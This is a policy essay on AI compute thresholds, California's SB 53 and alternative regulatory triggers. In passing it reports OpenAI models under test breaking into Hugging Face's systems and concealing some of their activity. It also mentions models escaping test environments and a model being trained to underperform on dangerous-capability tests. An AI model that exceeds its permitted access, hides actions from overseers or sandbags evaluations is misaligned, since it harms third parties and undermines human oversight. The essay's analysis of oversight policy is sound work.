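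Early in 2025, Anthropic had already told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). At Heim and Koessler's price, $30 million buys about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the stated cost is consistent with a model below 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but by McCandlish's account, most of the models it released in 2026 were still below that threshold.

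Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim, and it makes the company look good. Anthropic says it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it acknowledges that it can't see their data. But the claim is probably true, because McCandlish used it to argue for a lower threshold that he expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and companies don't usually invent facts to be regulated more. The more important problem is that it covers only one developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took several times 10^26 FLOP to train and scored within two points of Claude Fable 5.1.

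### Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what drives progress

METR's assessment supports part of McCandlish's account. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

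METR addressed why Anthropic is progressing faster than it used to, but how much of Anthropic's progress comes from compute is still unknown. If a company's training compute tripled every year, both before and after its progress sped up, growth in compute would explain none of the acceleration, even if it still produced half of each year's improvement.

METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier rate may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

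Google DeepMind gave a different account in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress and that its internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment. By late November, according to The News International, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless things changed quickly or he was describing AI's contribution more loosely than the October report did.

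Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, is a case closer to Google DeepMind's. It was a large jump over its predecessors. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", and adds that the company had probably scaled up training compute as well. If so, Anthropic's sharpest step of the year came with a larger training run, while many of its steadier improvements did not, and both labs could be describing the same pattern.

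There is therefore good evidence that a leading developer can make large gains below 10^26 FLOP, but only poor evidence about how much of the frontier's progress would continue if training runs stopped growing.

### Compute for experiments

Developing better algorithms also takes compute. Researchers have to train models to test new training methods, and most of their ideas fail. The final model's total includes none of that compute.

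A model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the dependence explicit:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour while compute stays fixed speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Doubling only compute gives a factor of 1.37, and doubling both gives 2. To reach METR's factor of 1.9 by adding labour alone, a company would need the equivalent of 3.2 times as many researchers.

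Tadepalli argues that no sensible company would leave compute fixed. If AI lets a company's researchers test twice as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy twice as many chips to test them on. When he includes this growth in compute, the share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI drops from METR's 80% to under half. The exponents roughly explain the drop, because labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect when labour and compute grow by the same factor, and 55% of 80% is 44%. He says the conclusion doesn't rely on this particular equation. However, it depends on how much Anthropic's research compute grew because of AI, and a company might have bought the chips anyway.

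Gundlach and colleagues' result implies that experiments take more compute than they first appear to. If the most valuable improvements help only at large scale, a lab that tests ideas on small models will discard some of them. In the invented example above, a design that gives a 16-fold gain at 10^24 FLOP looks useless at 10^20. Developers with a lot of compute can run tests at the sizes where the difference shows. If they publish the result, a rival can copy it using only the compute needed for the final run.

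So capability is still partly linked to compute, but to the compute used for experiments as well as for the final training run. If a company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP on experiments and 5 × 10^25 on training the resulting model, a threshold on the final run counts only a tenth as much compute as went into the experiments. GPT-5, with its smaller training run and larger research budget, was probably an example.

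### If AI does the research

McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes on more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

Tadepalli's paper on the intelligence explosion examines how far this could go with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. In his model, AI progress helps research by improving both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research each chip supports on those tasks. Neither can substitute for the other. If AI is very efficient but can do only half of the tasks, people remain the bottleneck on the rest. If it can do almost every task but needs a lot of compute for each, the available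 chips support too little research.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of return are above 1. For efficiency, a return of 1 means that doubling the total research done so far doubles the amount of automated research the chips can support. Below 1, each round of progress supports less research than the next round requires. He estimates from past trends that the return is 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress took off in 49% of his simulations.

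The result depends mostly on g, the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth took off, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. So g, which also determines how quickly a threshold goes out of date, is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could run away by itself.

In Tadepalli's estimates, the chips only run AI researchers, and he acknowledges leaving out any limit on training or experiments. If experiments are the scarce input, his estimates are too high for a company that can't get more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic could buy more compute during that time. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of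 model training on its own.

Even a modest speed-up in efficiency research would make a fixed compute threshold outdated sooner. If the research ran twice as fast, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would become ninefold. A capability level that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would then take 1.1 × 10^25 after one year and 1.4 × 10^23 after three. The compute needed would fall tenfold about every 13 months, and legislatures rarely revise technical limits that often.

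Proposals for international agreements face the same problem, because many of them rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of compute monitored must be large from the start or grow over time. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such plans because it suggested that unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough to train dangerous models. Nesov was less alarmed, reasoning that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, which is a large and visible project. If efficiency tripled each year, it would take about 10^25 FLOP by the beginning of 2029.

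## California's 10^26 line and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53, California's law on the largest AI models, had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident. Anthropic wants such rules to start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute instead of SB 53's 10^26. Lowering the threshold alone would not have made the incident reportable, because the incident also fell short of the level of harm at which SB 53 requires a report.

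### How 10^26 became the American figure

California's 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to give the federal government safety test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. No known model had used that much compute, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, whereas the EU's 10^25 threshold covered the largest models of the time. The 10^26 threshold was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had done so.

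By then California's legislators had copied the threshold. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It let a state agency set new thresholds from 2027.

The cost test would have raised the effective threshold as chips got cheaper. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If that price halves every two years, $100 million buys 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would not be covered. Their estimate was optimistic, but even at twice that price, the cost test would have become harder to meet than the compute test within about a year.

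Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected to "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower second attempt, which has the same 10^26 threshold.

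SB 53 changed a good deal in the Legislature. The July version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), applied the compute test to the developer. A company that had trained or begun to train one model above 10^26 had duties for its foundation models in general, though it could explain in its safety plan why it left some out. That version also would have let the Attorney General redefine, from 2027, which developers the law covered.

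By September, amendments had excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. *SB 53* (2025), the committee's second analysis, lists both changes among those meant to address opponents' concerns. In place of the Attorney General's adjustments, the state's Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

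| Rule | What has to exceed 10^26 | Money test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | The model | None | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | The model | Training cost over $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | One of the developer's models | None (committee proposed $100 million in revenue) | Attorney General, from 2027 |
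| SB 53, as signed | The model | Revenue over $500 million for the full duties | The Legislature |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, but according to KPMG (2026) it gives a state office the job of updating the law's definitions as technology develops. New York could therefore correct an outdated threshold without passing a new law.

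### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 calls a model above the threshold a frontier model. The law's compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore totals 1.1 × 10^26 and falls under the law. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or inference, whereas the EU's guidelines have explicit rules for the first two.

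A company is a frontier developer under California's law only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of training compute itself. The law doesn't cover a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, however much the model improves, unless the company's own training exceeds that threshold. The EU's one-third rule for modified models applies at a much lower level of compute.

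All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

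The framework must also explain how the company decides that it has modified a model enough to need new disclosures. The law uses training compute to select models, but it doesn't specify how much compute or capability must change before new disclosures are due, so developers judge that themselves.

Developers don't have to publish a model's training compute, so outsiders can't tell which models the law covers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

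### Why the incident was not reportable

At the same August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That threshold depends on the law's definition of a critical safety incident, most of which legislators had narrowed between July and September 2025.

| Type of incident | July 2025 version | September 2025 version |
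|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters) | Any | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Over 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
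| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Any, outside a test designed to elicit deception | The same, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face incident, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, which rules out the first three types. The incident comes closest to the fourth, because outside investigators found that the models had concealed some of their activity. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the committee's wording excludes only deception, and only in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The lawyer would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

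The July version would probably have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told KQED that the models had harmed a third party. Damage to property rights was enough under that version's wording on loss of control. It also covered a large developer's models regardless of how much compute each one used. OpenAI almost certainly qualified as a large developer, because by July 2026 it must have at least begun training GPT-6 Astra, which is roughly estimated to take 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

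The signed law separately requires that a reportable incident involve a frontier model, a category defined by training compute. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, but has not published the training compute of either. The table shows which changes to the law would have made the incident reportable, assuming that all the models involved were trained with more than 10^25 operations.

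| Version of the law | If all the models were below 10^26 | If at least one was above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as signed | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Threshold lowered to 10^25, same harm test | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Same threshold, harm test widened to this kind of intrusion | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Both changes | Reportable | Reportable |

The harm test alone was enough to exclude the incident. The compute threshold may also have excluded it, but lowering that threshold without changing the harm test would have made no difference.

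Wiener told Mission Local that his original bill would have covered the incident. His argument about harm is good, because the California Legislature's *SB 1047* required developers to report each safety incident affecting a covered model, and an incident only had to increase the risk of serious harm, not cause it. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold, plus the cost test, and no agency could have changed either before 2027. Wiener is right only if at least one of OpenAI's models was above both.

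California has since sued OpenAI under more general law. In a November suit, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Neither of the state's claims depends on training compute, but a lawsuit comes after the fact and doesn't give the state the early warning that incident reports are meant to provide.

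### The state's November report

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws, including wider incident reporting. The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November and drew on advice from four outside experts. Anthropic's McCandlish cites the report as a source on the law's failure to cover the Hugging Face incident.

The recommendations mainly concern companies the law already covers. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, lists wider reporting of safety incidents, a 48-hour reporting deadline in place of 15 days, independent audits, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Of these, only wider reporting could have brought the Hugging Face incident to the state's attention. A shorter deadline helps only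 when an incident has to be reported.

The report may also make the compute threshold less important. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises one proposal as baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Taken literally, that proposal needs no compute threshold. But the same summary calls for independent oversight of "powerful" models, and CalMatters mentions shutdown requirements for developers of "large AI systems". Legislators would still have to decide which models count as powerful or large, and their existing definition uses the 10^26 threshold.

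Legislators will probably not act quickly. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, and an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, two years after SB 53 came into force. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a new threshold of 10^25 would roughly restore the law's original reach on the day it took effect, then begin to fall behind again.

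### OpenAI's request and Anthropic's lower threshold

Which companies SB 53 should cover is still an open question. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but a month after the incident it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and would need stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

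This request fits the Hugging Face incident because it concerns models under test and does not require deaths or billion-dollar losses. It would also settle when a model in training comes under the law. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model in a run of 3 × 10^26 operations is below that amount for the first third of the run. OpenAI's changes would not lower the threshold, however, so a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still not be covered.

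Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed covering large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 operations. This would cover most of the Claude models that McCandlish described, if their training used that much compute. But the Hugging Face incident would still not have been reportable without a wider definition of an incident, as the table above shows.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to a proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that the threshold would burden smaller developers, while richer companies could absorb the costs. He put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

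OpenAI's request met a similar suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one expert's view that tougher rules could help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI says its new safeguards have required substantial engineering work and delayed research. The concern is weaker at a threshold of 10^26 because a training run of that size costs around $35 million in 2026, even at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price, adjusted for cheaper chips. A run of 10^25 costs a tenth of that, which a modest start-up can afford.

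Whether a 10^25 threshold would apply to such a start-up depends on how legislators combine it with the revenue test. If it covered only companies above $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's full duties do, the start-up would have no duties. If California changed 10^26 to 10^25 in SB 53, the start-up would have to report incidents and publish the short report on each model, because those duties apply regardless of revenue. The short report adds little work, since the law accepts the model card that many developers already publish. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a law that required audits and full risk frameworks from every developer above 10^25.

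His figure of 10^27 FLOP is close to the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used at most a tenth of that. 5 × 10^25 FLOP is a twentieth of his figure and only five times the 10^25 threshold Anthropic wants. If a model trained with that much compute can be near the frontier, the hundredfold gap between 10^25 and 10^27 doesn't show that Anthropic's threshold is too low.

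Sacks is right that a 10^25 threshold also covers models far from the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is well above it. Capable and weak models now overlap so much in training compute that no single threshold separates them well. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 for the EU because so many older models exceed 10^25. If the EU adopted their recommendation and California adopted Anthropic's, the two would swap thresholds. The proposals conflict less than they seem to, because the EU, unlike California, has no revenue test to limit how many companies are covered.

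### What the incident shows about the filter

The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about whether the 10^26 threshold picks out the right models. The definition of an incident failed whether or not any of the models was above the threshold, but the threshold itself failed only if all of them were below it. Even then, one case isn't enough to tell how often a compute threshold misses dangerous models or catches harmless ones.

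The incident does support Heim and Koessler's point that a model's training compute can be known early. OpenAI had not released one of the models, so a rule based on user numbers or published test scores would have missed it. SB 53 already covers internal use.

Other incidents could be a better test of the compute threshold. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent cases in which models got out of test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those either. If the Claude models involved were among those Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have excluded the incidents however much harm they caused. California could find out by requiring developers to state each model's training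 compute when they release it or report an incident. This would take them little extra work, because they already have to estimate the total to know whether the law applies.

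## Triggers based on capability, developer size or research compute

Critics of fixed compute thresholds have proposed four main alternatives: a compute threshold that moves with the largest training run, a test of the developer's size, a test of the model's capability, and a limit on the share of compute a company uses for research. Two cases from earlier sections show what each would have detected. One is OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1 in 2024, which probably increased training compute by less than a tenth. The other is a hypothetical 2026 frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold. That total is consistent with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

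### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Erben and colleagues suggested that the EU set its threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a threshold would keep the number of new models above it fairly steady.

A developer can still work out its own total before training starts. But it also needs to know its largest competitor's total, which is usually secret, so a regulator would have to publish an estimate. The largest run in late 2026 is probably GPT-6 Astra's, at very roughly 8 × 10^26 FLOP. That puts the threshold at about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but if the estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, the threshold could be anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26. The model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls within that range, so its legal status would depend on a guess about how long OpenAI ran its chips. The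 company with the largest run could also raise the threshold for everyone by overstating its total.

In 2024, the rule's threshold would have been 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute. GPT-4o and o1 were both probably above that, so the rule would have covered o1 before its release but would not have distinguished it from GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1, at about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, was just below the threshold. Within weeks of R1's release, xAI's Grok 3 raised the largest run above 10^26 FLOP, which would have put R1 much further below the threshold with no change in its capability.

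Legislators could instead lower the threshold every year to keep up with better algorithms. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the 10^26 threshold of October 2023 would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026. This lower threshold easily covers the 5 × 10^25 model, but also Llama 3.1 70B and many other models now far from the frontier. Epoch AI accepts that periodic updates could work if only pretraining methods were improving. It thinks they would probably be insufficient because developers keep adding new kinds of training, and nobody knows well how much capability each one adds. A schedule based on past pretraining gains would have missed the roughly tenfold gain that came with o1.

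### The developer's spending or revenue

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulation should apply to companies instead of models. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The paper compares AI with finance, where regulators supervise whole banks because products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, takes years to develop and stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug individually.

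The o1 release is one of their main examples. OpenAI launched o1-mini alongside it, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. A test based on research spending would have covered both models. OpenAI was projected to spend about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so a law with that test would have applied from January, eight months before o1-preview came out. Anthropic also spends far more than $1 billion a year on research, so it would be covered however little compute it used for any one model.

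But OpenAI would have been over the spending limit both before and after o1, so the spending test alone wouldn't have revealed the step. Whether the step came to light would depend on the duties of developers over the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that these developers report at regular intervals whether they have found major new capabilities, and report separately any decision likely to bring a substantial gain. The decision could be to release a new model, use a new training method or build an existing model into a new system. This wording would cover both o1 and the software changes that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3, without anyone having to define a "new model". But someone at the company would still have to decide what counts as substantial, which is also a weakness of Anthropic's current policy.

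Auditors already check company accounts, so spending is easier to verify than training compute. A developer could try to stay under a spending limit by dividing its research among several companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Recording research as product engineering would be harder to notice. A revenue test, like the $500 million one in California's SB 53, is harder to evade this way, but it misses a laboratory that spends heavily for years before it sells anything.

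Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending limit to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. That is probably right if the aim is to find the leading companies, but a spending limit meant to control a particular danger goes out of date faster than a compute threshold, because cheaper hardware adds to the effect of better algorithms. At the combined rate of 3.9 times a year given earlier, a capability that cost $1 billion to train in 2025 would cost about $66 million in 2027. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate once dangerous capabilities spread to companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to that.

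Some proposals combine company size with compute. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, has a scale test that requires a company to meet two of six criteria. These are a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, training compute above 10^26 FLOP, and a minimum number of employees. A company that crosses the compute threshold must therefore still meet another criterion, and a company can pass the test without crossing it.

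Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another combination, in which training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP brings all of the developer's risky activities under the law. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was close to this. If Claude Fable 5 was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov guesses, such a rule would also cover Anthropic's smaller models.

### Dangerous-capability tests and general indexes

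A more direct approach is to test what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for the risks in question. Developers, government institutes or outside evaluators could run the tests, but only once the model is at least partly trained.

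Capability tests can measure one dangerous ability, such as hacking, or combine many benchmarks into a general score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the government track frontier models with such an index. It recommends including private benchmarks, which are harder for companies to train for, and using the scores to adjust limits on how companies use their compute.

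An index could also replace the old retesting rules. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds about 10 points, Anthropic's former fourfold rule corresponds to about 6 points. On the index in Kaplan's article, o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o, so a 6-point rule would have required new tests. OpenAI could have learned this before the release by running the benchmarks on an unfinished version, but outsiders would have had to wait. The rule would also cover the model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP if it scored at least 6 points more than the last model tested, because the score isn't calculated from training compute.

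The 6-point rule fails in a more recent case. GPT-6 Astra scored only 4 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI, so the rule wouldn't have required new tests. But OpenAI tested Astra and found it had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A large gain in one dangerous ability can barely change an average over many subjects. Growth in training compute may have been the better warning, since Astra was OpenAI's largest training run.

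Tests of specific dangers avoid the averaging, but if the law applies only after a developer finds a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan call these incentives "quite perverse", and add that capabilities are hardest to pin down during training, when some of the dangers may first appear. They would accept a trigger for clearly dangerous capabilities if lawmakers drafted it cautiously. The incentive to avoid testing is much weaker if the law requires testing by companies selected in some other way, such as by spending.

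A developer can also cheat by training a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test, or by not trying hard to get its best performance. Even honest testers can greatly underestimate a model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low early scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Companies want high scores on well-known public benchmarks because customers look at them, which gives a general index some protection against deliberate underperformance. Dangerous-capability tests lack this protection because companies don't advertise high scores for abilities such as helping with biological weapons.

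Tests also become less informative as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6, which Nesov thinks was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, is an example. METR's time-horizon estimate was precise enough to show that the model was among the most capable, but not to measure how much it had improved on its predecessor.

Lifland and colleagues also propose limiting how capable a model may be if a company uses it to automate AI research. Their best guess at how to do this is to allow only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, which doesn't involve measuring capability. Their preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly, for example to less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. That would allow a risk of about 11% a year, and they acknowledge that such subjective judgements leave room for government malice or incompetence.

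### How a company divides its compute

Compute thresholds count the operations that go into one model and ignore most of the research behind it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose accounting for all of a company's compute and then limiting the share that goes into making models more capable. The accounting has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including how long it ran, who started it, and which model and data it used.
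2. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company converts different chips into a common unit.
3. The company publishes the totals for each category, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of about 30 research projects that it says don't improve capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

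In their example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities and 19% to serve customers. After it slows down, it uses 20% for capabilities and 51% for customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

The disclosures would not have revealed o1. If GPT-4o took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the reasoning training that produced o1 took a tenth as much, the reasoning training cost about $1.4 million at Heim and Koessler's price. OpenAI's $5 billion for research compute comes to about $190 million every two weeks. Even if all of o1's reasoning training had fallen within one reporting period, it would have been less than 1% of the research total. That is smaller than the error in the disclosures, which the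 full version of the proposal is meant to keep to about 6% by using more checks than the basic method includes.

For the model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the accounts capture much more, including the company's experiments, the compute for synthetic data, and the compute for the teacher model if the company trained its own. None of this measures how capable the model is. But if Tadepalli is right that research compute drives much of Anthropic's acceleration, limiting that compute should delay the next capability step, even though nobody can predict when that step will come.

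Limiting the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research does not limit the amount, because a company that cuts this share from 66% to 20% while its stock of chips grows 3.3-fold can do as much research as before. It could also run experiments on chips left out of the accounts or label capabilities work as something else, two of the methods that most worry Larsen and Dean. To avoid the labelling problem, Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work whose code and outputs they must publish, with limited exceptions, leaving 5% for everything else. Publication would discourage companies from hiding valuable new methods in the safety share, because competitors could copy them.

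In November 2026, California Governor Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). On 7 December, state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of compute that leading developers spend on recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. Developers would publish monthly compute reports, independent evaluators would verify them, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

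A second article from the same outlet, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes a weaker power, under which the office could intervene only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. A standing cap needs only an account of compute, but this power would also need a measure of how fast capability is growing. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, so the state would need some measure of speed in either case.

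### What compute still does better

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, makes much the same practical case for compute thresholds as Heim and Koessler. It adds that a threshold set at very expensive training runs automatically exempts smaller developers. Epoch AI notes that compute totals are also comparable between organisations. Caputo (2025) points out that when pretraining drove progress, governments could see which companies were scaling up, roughly predict how much better the next model would be, and prepare for it.

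The table compares the alternatives with California's fixed threshold, using the assumptions above.

| Trigger | When the number is known | Step from GPT-4o to o1 | Model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Before training | Not registered | Not covered |
| A tenth of the largest run | Before training, if the largest run is known | Both models covered, step not registered | Depends on the estimate for Astra |
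| $1 billion in research spending | Up to a year ahead, from spending plans | Both models covered, step registered only if OpenAI reports it | Covered |
| 6-point rise on an index | When someone tests the model | Registered | Registered if the rise is large enough |
| Share of compute spent on research | Every two weeks or every month | Too small to see | Research counted, capability not measured |

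Some of compute's advantages as a trigger have weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a legal definition now has to answer. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If models keep learning after release, does all the compute used to run them count as training? If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, does the law cover new models that use it? Verification is also still mostly theoretical, and a spending test spares small developers more directly than a compute threshold does.

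Ball had earlier argued, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that thresholds encourage companies to use less compute to avoid scrutiny. This objection is minor because companies already save a lot of money by training efficiently. An index creates a worse incentive, because a company could avoid scrutiny by making its model look weaker than it is.

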